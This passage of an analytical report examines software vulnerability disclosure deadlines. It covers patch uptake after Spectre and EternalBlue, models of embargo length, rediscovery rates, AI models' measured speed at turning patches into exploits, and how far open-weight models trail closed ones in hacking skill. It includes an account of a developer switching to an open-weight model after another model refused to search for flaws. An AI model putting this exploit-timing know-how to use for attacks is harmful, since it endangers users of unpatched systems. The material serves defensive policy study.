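Cloud companies reported much higher coverage, nearly complete in Amazon's case, but these are their own accounts and describe only their own machines. Customers still had to update the operating systems they ran on those machines.

Processor microcode coverage is harder to count because it could fall as well as rise. When Intel withdrew its faulty updates in late January, some owners who had installed them promptly had reason to remove them. Fully patched machines also soon needed more patches. In April, Rapid7 (2018) noted that Microsoft had issued "yet another Spectre patch" for one version of Windows 10.

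The evidence suggests that seven months of secrecy led to high patch coverage at the large clouds, very low coverage on phones, and something in between on office computers. It is too weak to support a single figure.

### EternalBlue: 59 days with a fix available

In the next case, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when the exploit became public. EternalBlue exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) announced the fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers, a group that had been publishing stolen hacking tools, leaked the exploit. Microsoft said the same day that updates were available, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). On 12 May WannaCry, a ransomware program that locked computers' files and demanded payment to release them, used EternalBlue to spread around the world.

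Windows users had the fix for 59 days before WannaCry spread, and for the last 28 days anyone could download the exploit. Virus Bulletin counts more than 230,000 infected computers in over 150 countries, and other estimates run from 200,000 to 300,000. These counts are lower than the number of vulnerable machines, because on WannaCry's first evening a researcher found a way to switch it off.

A well-publicised fix went uninstalled in England's National Health Service (NHS). *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the WannaCry attack had affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices, and NHS England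 estimated that hospitals had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch. But it could not order them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. It concluded that organisations with good security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones did not act. Trusts generally had not seen a cyberattack as a danger to patients.

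Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the trusts could have installed the March fix. Many news reports blamed Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, but the auditors found that it ran on only about 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment. Some of the XP machines were built into equipment such as MRI scanners, which only the manufacturer could update, and manufacturers' support was often poor. A trust could have protected a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, though this would have meant doing some work by hand. Properly managed firewalls would also have kept WannaCry out of trusts that had not patched.

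The pattern was similar elsewhere. The security ratings firm BitSight examined 160,000 infected computers and found that 67% ran Windows 7 without the latest updates, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. But a study of victims cannot show what share of all Windows computers lacked the fix, and the direct evidence on that is patchy:

- Qualys (2018), which scans companies' computers for flaws, saw detections jump after the fix came out, as customers looked for the flaw, and then decline gradually until mid-April.
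- A month after WannaCry, Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* counted at least 91,081 vulnerable machines among 2.3 million that offered file sharing over the internet. Shodan is a search engine for connected devices.
- In the summer of 2017 Elad Erez of the security company Imperva released a free scanner, which Help Net Security's *EternalBlue vulnerability scanner statistics reveal there are exposed hosts worldwide* describes. In its first 12 days it found about one machine in nine vulnerable. Erez told Threatpost he had expected 7% or 8%.

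Shodan's count comes to 4%, but more than a third of the 2.3 million ran Samba, a separate file-sharing program that did not have this flaw. Leaving those out raises the share for Windows to more than 6%. Most office computers do not offer file sharing to the whole internet, so Shodan could not detect them. Erez's scanner could check them, but only where somebody chose to run it. People worried about the flaw were more likely to run it, and they may have had more unpatched machines than average or have already patched most of them.

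Even a small unpatched share is dangerous when an attack spreads by itself. If one machine in nine is vulnerable and the vulnerable ones are scattered at random, a network of 20 machines has about a 90% chance of containing at least one. The real chance is lower because one team often patches a whole office together. In late June, six weeks after WannaCry, a more destructive program called NotPetya also used EternalBlue to spread. Five years later, *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) still found 5,565 apparently vulnerable machines on the internet, though some were probably researchers' decoys.

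Computers that update automatically had probably installed the patch by the end of the 59 days. Nappa and colleagues cite an earlier study of 300 million users of Microsoft's update service, which found that 80% received a patch within 24 hours. Organisations commonly turn off automatic updates so that they can test patches first, and many NHS organisations then never installed the patch.

### How quickly people install patches in general

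EternalBlue might be an unusually bad case, so larger samples are a useful check. Nappa and colleagues tracked 1,593 flaws in ten common Windows programs, including browsers and document readers, using five years of records from 8.4 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. The flaws dated from 2008 to 2012, so the results are old, but few later studies have covered as many computers.

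Vendors were prompt, and patching began within a week before or after publication for 77% of the flaws, but users were much slower. Among the 54 flaws with known exploit dates, the median share of computers already patched when an exploit appeared was at most 14%. The true figure may be lower, since attackers had probably used some exploits before anyone recorded them. A typical patch took 45 days to reach half of the affected computers, and 18 days to reach half of those belonging to security analysts. Only 37% of patches reached 90% of affected computers during the study.

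Automatic updates helped, though by less than their makers' figures suggested. Chrome, Google's browser, updated itself silently and was the fastest of the ten programs, but it took 246 days to reach 90% of computers. An earlier analysis of visits to Google's servers had found 97% of active copies up to date within 21 days. Both findings can be right, because the server data covered only browsers in use, while Symantec's records included unused copies. The researchers showed that even unused copies are a risk, because an attacker could trick a computer into opening an old version of a program when its owner normally used the new one.

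Recent figures mostly cover flaws that attackers are known to use, which the US agency CISA lists in a catalogue. Anyone who follows security news has reason to fix these first. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. According to CyberScoop, these figures cover more than 13,000 organisations.

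Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* follows each flaw on each machine, starting from the day CISA listed it. The latest set has 527 million records, from November 2024 to October 2025.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

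When organisations fixed a flaw, the median time from detection was nine days in both years. But the number of entries grew by 78%, and a larger share stayed open. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a maximum pace, a "speed of light", when it depends on people's approval and scheduled maintenance. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells software to automate patching, and Verizon drew on Qualys's records, so the two reports are not independent. The counts are still more useful than Qualys's sales argument, because they include flaws that nobody fixed, which the median leaves out.

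Most flaws are never exploited, but defenders cannot be sure in advance which ones will be. Qualys counted 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, of which only 357, or 0.74%, could be exploited remotely, had working demonstration code and were in use by attackers. In February 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws held 1,517 of the 315,354 ever published, about one in 200. Earlier research that Nappa and colleagues cite put the exploited share at 15%. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers define exploitation and what they can observe.

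Attackers had used 26 of the 52 catalogued flaws for which Qualys had complete histories before the public knew of them, so patching after disclosure was too late to prevent the first attacks. The 52 were probably better-known cases than average. For other flaws, defenders had time to patch but did not use it, much as with EternalBlue. Attackers first exploited a flaw in WebLogic, Oracle's software for running business applications, 71 days after it was published, but the average organisation took 242 days to fix it.

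### What a half-life predicts

Patching is often described as exponential decay. If the half-life is 30 days, half of the exposed machines get the fix in the first 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. The share still exposed t days after publication is (1/2)^(t/30). Nappa and colleagues report that Rescorla measured a half-life of 6.3 days for an OpenSSL flaw in 2002, and that Ramos found 20 to 30 days in a large collection of Qualys scans. A half-life of 30 days is at the slow end of these estimates.

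The table compares an invented flaw under three conditions. It assumes that the fix is ready on the day of publication and that nobody can install it sooner.

| | 45-day embargo, 30-day half-life | 90-day embargo, 30-day half-life | 45-day embargo, 15-day half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed 30 days after publication | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Exposed after 60 days | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Exposed after 90 days | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
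| Average exposure per machine after publication | 43 days | 43 days | 22 days |
| Average exposure per machine, embargo included | 88 days | 133 days | 67 days |

The average exposure after publication is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), so halving the half-life also halves the average exposure. Doubling the embargo does not change this average, and it adds 45 days in which every machine is open to anyone who finds the flaw independently. A longer embargo helps only when it changes one of the assumptions, such as when a vendor would otherwise have missed the date or when cloud companies can install the fix in secret.

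### Why the curve flattens

In Qualys's latest records, one machine in eleven was still exposed after a year. With a constant half-life of 30 days, only about one in 4,500 would have been. The half-life implied by those records grows from about 22 days between the first and fourth weeks to 82 days over the next two months and more than 300 days in the second half of the year.

This happens because machines that update themselves, or have attentive owners, get the fix early and drop out of the count of vulnerable machines. Those left are increasingly ones that nobody can or will update. Many of the machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed after the first two weeks, for example, were embedded devices. Qualys attributes the long tail in its data to systems too important to interrupt, old designs, unclear ownership, limits on when staff may make changes, and a lack of automatic installation. In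 its records, laptops and other everyday devices typically got a fix within 14 days, while a flaw in Cisco's network equipment took a median of 232 days. Fixed machines can also become vulnerable again, since people sometimes install an old program that brings the flaw back.

Two groups of machines are enough to reproduce the shape. Suppose 80% of machines have a half-life of 15 days and the other 20% have a half-life of 300 days. The share still exposed would be 41% after 28 days, 17% after 91, 13% after 182 and 9% after 364. The last three figures are close to what Qualys found, although real machines surely do not fall into two neat groups.

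In this invented mixture, the average machine is exposed for 104 days after publication, and the slow fifth accounts for 83% of total exposure. Halving the half-life of the fast machines would save an average of 9 days of exposure per machine, and halving that of the slow ones would save 43. Qualys found a milder version of the same imbalance with Follina, a Windows flaw that attackers exploited through Word documents. About 70% of the exposure after publication came after day 23, by which time organisations had fixed more than half of their machines.

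## How long should the secrecy last?

A vendor with three months to fix a flaw can test its repair more carefully than one with three weeks. But it is under less pressure to finish, and anyone else studying the same code has longer to find the flaw. Economists have tried to calculate the best length for an embargo, and since 2026 AI models have been changing the inputs to that calculation.

### What a deadline does to a vendor

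Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, describe a game between two players. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period of length T, after which it will publish the flaw. The vendor then chooses the time τ at which it will release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, so the cost of the patch, C(τ), falls as τ grows. Users' losses, L(τ, T), rise the longer they go without a patch, and rise faster once the flaw is public. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of those losses, for instance through customers who leave. In simplified form:

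- The vendor minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T).
- Society as a whole would minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T).

Because λ is normally less than 1, the vendor patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can't order it to patch sooner, but a shorter T makes delay expensive sooner.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 16 units a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, and a patch that takes τ days costs it 3,600/τ units. Everyone installs the patch the day it appears. The last two columns repeat the calculation with losses during secrecy four times as high, as they might be if many more attackers found the flaw themselves.

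| Deadline | Patch ready | Total cost | Patch ready, higher secret losses | Total cost, higher secret losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 120 | 150 | Day 60 | 300 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 130 | Day 60 | 300 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 120 | Day 60 | 300 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 150 | Day 30 | 240 |
| 15 days | Day 30 | 375 | Day 30 | 420 |

With the lower losses, a vendor left to itself takes 120 days, twice as long as it should, and a 60-day deadline is best. A 15-day deadline is by far the worst, because the vendor has no reason to finish before day 30 even with the flaw public, which leaves users exposed for 15 days. When losses during secrecy quadruple, the best deadline falls only by half, to 30 days, because rushing a patch becomes steadily more expensive.

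Arora and colleagues broadly agree that the planner should shorten the protected period to make the vendor work faster. They find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, publication does less harm and the planner can set a shorter period, though users who cannot apply the workaround may be worse off.

The theory fits a company that could lose customers. A volunteer maintainer has no customers to lose and may already be spending every free evening on the project. Like the 15-day deadline in the table, a tight deadline for such a maintainer makes the flaw public without speeding up the patch.

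There is evidence that publicity makes vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared patch dates in records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and all vendors patched severe flaws faster. The study measured the effect of actual publication, whereas a finder who sets a deadline hopes that the threat of publication will be enough. Project Zero's early record with its 90-day deadline suggests that the threat often is enough, although it doesn't show how many vendors would have met the date anyway.

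### How often someone else finds the flaw

The other quantity the planner needs is the chance of rediscovery. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure it and got rather different answers.

RAND, an American research institute, had access to a private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to the public, gathered between 2002 and 2016. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile after a year, and only 40% after 14 years. Flaws in the collection remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

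*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined reported flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. The first version, published in July 2017, found that two or more people independently discovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Later that month, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) announced two mistakes in the paper. The revised version, published in October, replaced that range, which people still quote, with an overall rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

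If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a yearly chance p is equivalent to 1 − (1 − p)^(t/365) over t days. The last two rows of the table use invented rates.

| Chance within a year | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 15% (original, low end) | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
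| 20% (original, high end) | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 17.2% | 31.5% | 43.3% |

Most of the gap between the studies probably comes from the kinds of flaw they counted. The owners of RAND's collection wanted exploits that would keep working, so they had reason to value flaws that other people were unlikely to notice. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported in some of the most heavily searched software in the world, where companies pay for each new find. Neither team could detect people who found a flaw and told nobody. The security company Flashpoint points out that RAND wanted matching data on its source's adversaries but could not get it. Both figures may therefore be too low, and the people they miss are the ones most likely to attack.

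It is also a poor assumption that rediscoveries are spread evenly over time. RAND's rate for short intervals was less than 1%, below the 1.4% in the table. For the other study, the formula's estimate is too low, and by a much larger margin. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of all rediscovery in Chrome and Android came in the first month after the original report. For Android, that means at least 13% of all flaws were rediscovered within a month, whereas the formula gives 2%. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, the team's summary of the uncorrected paper, gave similarly high early rates for Android of 13.9% within 60 days and 19% within 90.

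One plausible reason is that researchers tend to look in the same places at the same time, for example when new code or a new search tool comes out. Several teams found Meltdown in much this way. If this explanation is right, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents fewer rediscoveries than the table suggests, because most would have happened in the first 30 days.

### When many people run the same model

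People who use the same AI model to search the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that several people running the same tools produce duplicate reports. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no rate. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 measurements for flaws that AI models find. The best evidence so far is a handful of cases such as the PHP flaw, which three organisations reported within two weeks. People notice such cases because several finders reported the same flaw, so the cases can't show how common rediscovery is.

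This has led some open-source developers to question embargoes on flaws found with language models. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on the oss-security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any such flaw, and to stop handling these flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026), a reply that quotes them both.

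Based on the table, at a yearly rediscovery rate of 12.7%, a 30-day deadline prevents about two more rediscoveries per 100 flaws than a 90-day one. But some vendors will need more than 30 days, and their users will face a public flaw with no patch. If that is at least as harmful as a rediscovery, the shorter deadline does more harm than good when more than two vendors in 100 miss it but would have finished by day 90. At a yearly rate of 90%, the shorter deadline prevents 26 rediscoveries per 100 flaws, so it could still be worthwhile with far more missed deadlines.

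This comparison leaves out the main benefit in Arora's model, that vendors work faster when the deadline is earlier. It also counts every rediscovery as harmful, although many finders report what they found. Still, the old rediscovery rates gave little reason to abandon 90 days, and a rate several times higher would give a strong reason. Having no embargo at all would be justified only if attackers nearly always had the flaw already or the vendor could fix it almost at once.

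### A published fix gives the flaw away

So far we have assumed that the danger ends when the patch appears, but attackers can study the patch and use what they learn during the patch gap.

Researchers automated part of this work long before language models. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that compared the old and new versions of a program and produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. The researchers warned that sending an update to users in stages lets people who get it early attack those who don't have it yet.

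Open-source projects have a further problem, because they often put a fix into their public code well before they ship it. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, studied how easily an attacker could pick out the security fixes among Firefox's ordinary changes. Many fixes linked to a bug report that the public could not open, which was a sign that the fix concerned security. On 260 of 300 days of development, an attacker could have used such links to identify a fix for a flaw that users still had. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then made its descriptions of changes vaguer. The researchers trained a program to rank changes by other clues, such as who had written them. An attacker who read the program's top two suggestions each day would have known of an unfixed flaw for about five extra months in an eight-month period. The researchers advised open-source projects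 to keep security patches secret until release.

Linux developers were still relying on obscurity in 2026. After a flaw called Copy Fail was published, Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were inadequate and posted a better one the same day. He followed the usual practice of making the code public but telling only a closed list of security engineers what it was for. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out why it mattered and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

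*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models can turn a patch into an exploit. An "N-day" is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. The researchers tested the models on 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs inside web pages. Each model received the code change, its location and Mozilla's severity rating, but no description of the flaw.

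Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. It took about 12 minutes to trigger the first and three hours for the whole set. It turned eight of them into working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, produced two exploits. The median fix in the study had been public for 19 days before Firefox users received it, and Firefox is one of the faster programs at delivering fixes.

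Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview again produced eight complete exploits, this time from 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000 in model use. Microsoft had described 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

These results come from the company that makes the models, which ran them with safeguards off. The Firefox tests used the engine alone, not the whole browser, and a real attacker must also find victims, reach them and avoid detection. The models also had an advantage over Barth's attacker, because someone had already picked out the security fixes for them. Even so, the differences in speed are so large that these caveats hardly matter. In an earlier analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, attackers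 took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Microsoft's automatic patching service takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices.

Attackers outside the laboratory also act quickly. Madhavapeddy cites two flaws from 2026 in programming tools. Attackers tried to exploit the one in marimo 9 hours after publication, though nobody had published an exploit to copy, and the one in Langflow after 20 hours. He also cites an industry estimate that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days. A negative average means that attacks typically began before the patch, so it reflects flaws that attackers found first as well as patches that they studied quickly.

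His own experience with the file-access flaw in cohttp, his OCaml web library, shows how short the interval can be. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in August 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 August | OCaml's security team receives the report |
| 14 August | Madhavapeddy posts the proposed fix publicly |
| 20 August | The corrected version is released |

Madhavapeddy quietly posted the fix so that other developers could check it. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits three reviewers besides him. He writes that in normal times, a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two would have been reasonable. But within about ten minutes of posting the fix, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw, and the corrected version was not released for another six days.

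He concluded that automated watchers were monitoring public code. That is likely, but the timing doesn't prove it, because requests of this kind are among the most common forms of background scanning on the internet and some might have arrived that afternoon anyway. He doesn't report that any of them succeeded. His experience with AI models is harder to explain as coincidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to help him search for related problems, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which found several. His AI agent then built an exploit for his own test server in under a minute.

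Hiding the fix until release, as Barth advised, would have closed the six-day gap but meant giving up the public review that Madhavapeddy wanted. It would not have shortened the longer gap between release and installation, which accounts for most of the exposure measured in the previous section.

### The new deadlines of November 2026

Within three days of each other, two of the organisations that find the most serious flaws changed their rules.

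| From | Who | When they publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 November 2026 | Project Zero | 90 days after the report |
| 1 January 2027 | Anthropic | 30 days after the report for flaws of high or critical severity, 45 days for others |
| 2 February 2027 | Project Zero | 60 days after the report |
| 3 January 2028 | Project Zero | 30 days after the report |

Project Zero now publishes a bug's details after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. Since 2021 it had followed a "90 + 30" rule, which gave a vendor up to 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it before the details came out. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, notes that Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days. The change is hardest on slow vendors. If a vendor finishes a patch on day 85, the details used to stay private until day 115 and now come out on day 90.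 A vendor that finishes on day 20 gets longer than before, because under the old rule the details would have come out on day 50, though it can ask Project Zero to publish sooner.

Silvanovich gives two reasons that follow from the evidence above. Models have made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and they have made patches so easy to read that she recommends assuming an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. On that assumption, the extra 30 days gave users only "a false sense of secrecy". Her third reason is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer argue with vendors over whether each fix is adequate or deserves more time. A fixed date needs no negotiation, so both sides can handle it automatically.

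Anthropic also says that a serious flaw is now unlikely to stay private for 90 days, and that models can help write the fixes. But unlike Project Zero, it will still wait after a patch appears before releasing full technical details, although for 30 days instead of 45. This fits awkwardly with Xiao's results, in which the company's own model needed only hours. The delay may still hinder less capable attackers, as long as nobody relies on it for protection.

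The other difference is that Anthropic gives severe flaws the shorter period. Project Zero ignores severity when setting dates, because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a mild one. Arora's model supports Anthropic's rule, since a flaw that does more damage each day justifies spending more to fix it quickly, even if the chance of rediscovery is the same. In practice the two rules differ less than they seem to, because Project Zero reports only serious flaws.

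Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often, and they raised three objections. Cutting the disclosure period immediately would make flaws public before vendors could fix them, which would help attackers. Strict deadlines might also lead vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones from other sources. And a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by reducing the period in stages, and Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some benefit in the short term.

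Volunteer maintainers often struggle with the number of reports. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage. He received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI. About three-quarters of them contained something worth examining. Getting a catalogue number for a flaw used to take two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, which is most of a 30-day embargo. Stenberg has found with curl that assessing a report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw.

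Anthropic says it will keep sending guidance with its reports, along with a patch or mitigation where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace before sending many flaws to one project. If a maintainer does not reply, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. These measures deal with the right bottleneck, but the company's backlog shows how hard it is to keep even to the old timetable. It still had unpublished reports of severe flaws that were more than 90 days old. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic has given those maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish.

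The PHP case suggests what a strict 30-day rule would do. The fix came out 71 days after Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. A 30-day limit would have ended on 10 September, leaving websites exposed to an unpatched public flaw for 41 days. A 60-day limit would have ended on 10 October, 11 days before the fix. The PHP team might have worked faster with a deadline, but the flaw was already its top priority, so it seems very unlikely that a deadline alone would have brought the fix forward by 41 days.

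### Flaws that take a year to fix

Both organisations allow exceptions. Project Zero occasionally gives extra time for hardware flaws, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a shared technical standard. Its new deadlines also don't cover flaws that a model has found but no human has reviewed. Flaws that attackers are already using get less time. Anthropic publishes them after seven days, and Project Zero handles them under a separate Google policy.

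Processor makers have long had much more time than any of these deadlines allow. Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, reported a flaw called Downfall to Intel on 24 August 2022. The flaw affected several generations of Intel chips and let one program steal data from another on the same processor. Intel published it on 8 August 2023, after a 349-day embargo. An earlier Intel flaw, Load Value Injection, stayed under embargo for about 11 months, until March 2020.

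Intel had to write and test new microcode for each affected generation, and computer makers and cloud companies then had to test it on their own machines. The Downfall fix could slow some work by up to half, so customers had good reason to want it tested. The faulty microcode that Intel issued for Spectre in January 2018 shows the risk of releasing a fix without enough testing. Secrecy is also easier to keep because a chip maker can prepare microcode in private, whereas the public Linux patches gave Meltdown away.

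More time doesn't guarantee a complete fix, however. In September 2018, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported another group of flaws in Intel's processors. Intel released fixes in May 2019, but the fixes missed a variant that the researchers said they had already demonstrated to the company. Intel asked them to keep the variant secret for another six months. Outsiders could not press for a better fix because they did not know one was needed. Arora's model predicts this drawback of long secrecy.

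Downfall and Load Value Injection were both kept secret before AI models could search for flaws as well as they can today. With a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, there is about a 5% chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 349-day embargo. If the rate were 50%, the chance would be 48%, and at 90% it would be 89%. Processors take as long to repair as they did in 2022, whatever the rediscovery rate, so Silvanovich urges every vendor to plan for a serious flaw becoming public before a patch is ready. That means having another way to protect users in the meantime, such as temporarily switching off the flawed part of the product.

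## How long does a closed model keep its lead?

Unlike an embargo, a closed AI model's lead has no agreed end date. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead in cyberattack skills at four to seven months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public that April, kept its lead for 143 days by one reasonable count. That is about two-thirds as long as the 216 days of secrecy over Spectre.

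### Matching models and subtracting dates

Testers measure a closed model's lead by giving the same tasks to an open-weight model and a series of older closed models. They find the earliest closed model that the open-weight model matches, and the lead is the time between the two release dates. Suppose the best closed models released in January and April scored 40% and 60%, and an open-weight model released in September scores 60%. It matches the April model, so the lead was five months.

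Small differences in the scores can change the estimated lead a lot. If the September model had scored 58%, a strict tester would match it only with the January model and report a lead of eight months. A tester who allowed for chance would still report five months, and one who drew a straight line between the two closed models' scores would report 5.3 months.

In July 2026, AISI used the matching method on two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.2 in June. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites, and finding and exploiting flaws. Eighteen tasks needed only a technical background, while the eight hardest were for people with at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's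 Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and a complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The estimate of four to seven months therefore combines two results for GLM-5.2, four months on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the networks. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

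AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it fails to follow a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the true lead a little shorter.

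A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had recorded. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

When an open-weight model catches up, the skill also becomes cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

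### Why the estimates differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, reached the same figure that AISI got from its narrow tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI combines many tests into one score with a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task.

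Another study used 291 tasks and had ten professional hackers help estimate how long each would take a person. It found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of hacking skill, the Cyber ECI. On 16 October 2026, it reported in *Open-weight models* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on this index and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

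| Open-weight model | Tester | Lag in cyber skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5 | Study with 291 timed tasks | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

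Epoch's figure is higher than most of AISI's, but this doesn't show that the lead grew between July and October. Epoch measured a newer open-weight model, after April's jump had moved the closed models further ahead. It also used its own index, whereas AISI matched models separately on each kind of test. AISI's result for the simulated networks is close to Epoch's.

The choice of tests can reverse whether the lag looks shorter in hacking or in general ability. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability, where it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI, however, found an average lag of four months in general ability in May, and later found a longer one in hacking.

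*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train a model on material resembling the public tests. The analysis also describes how private tests can overstate the gap. Testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, as AISI did, and faulty hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

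### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

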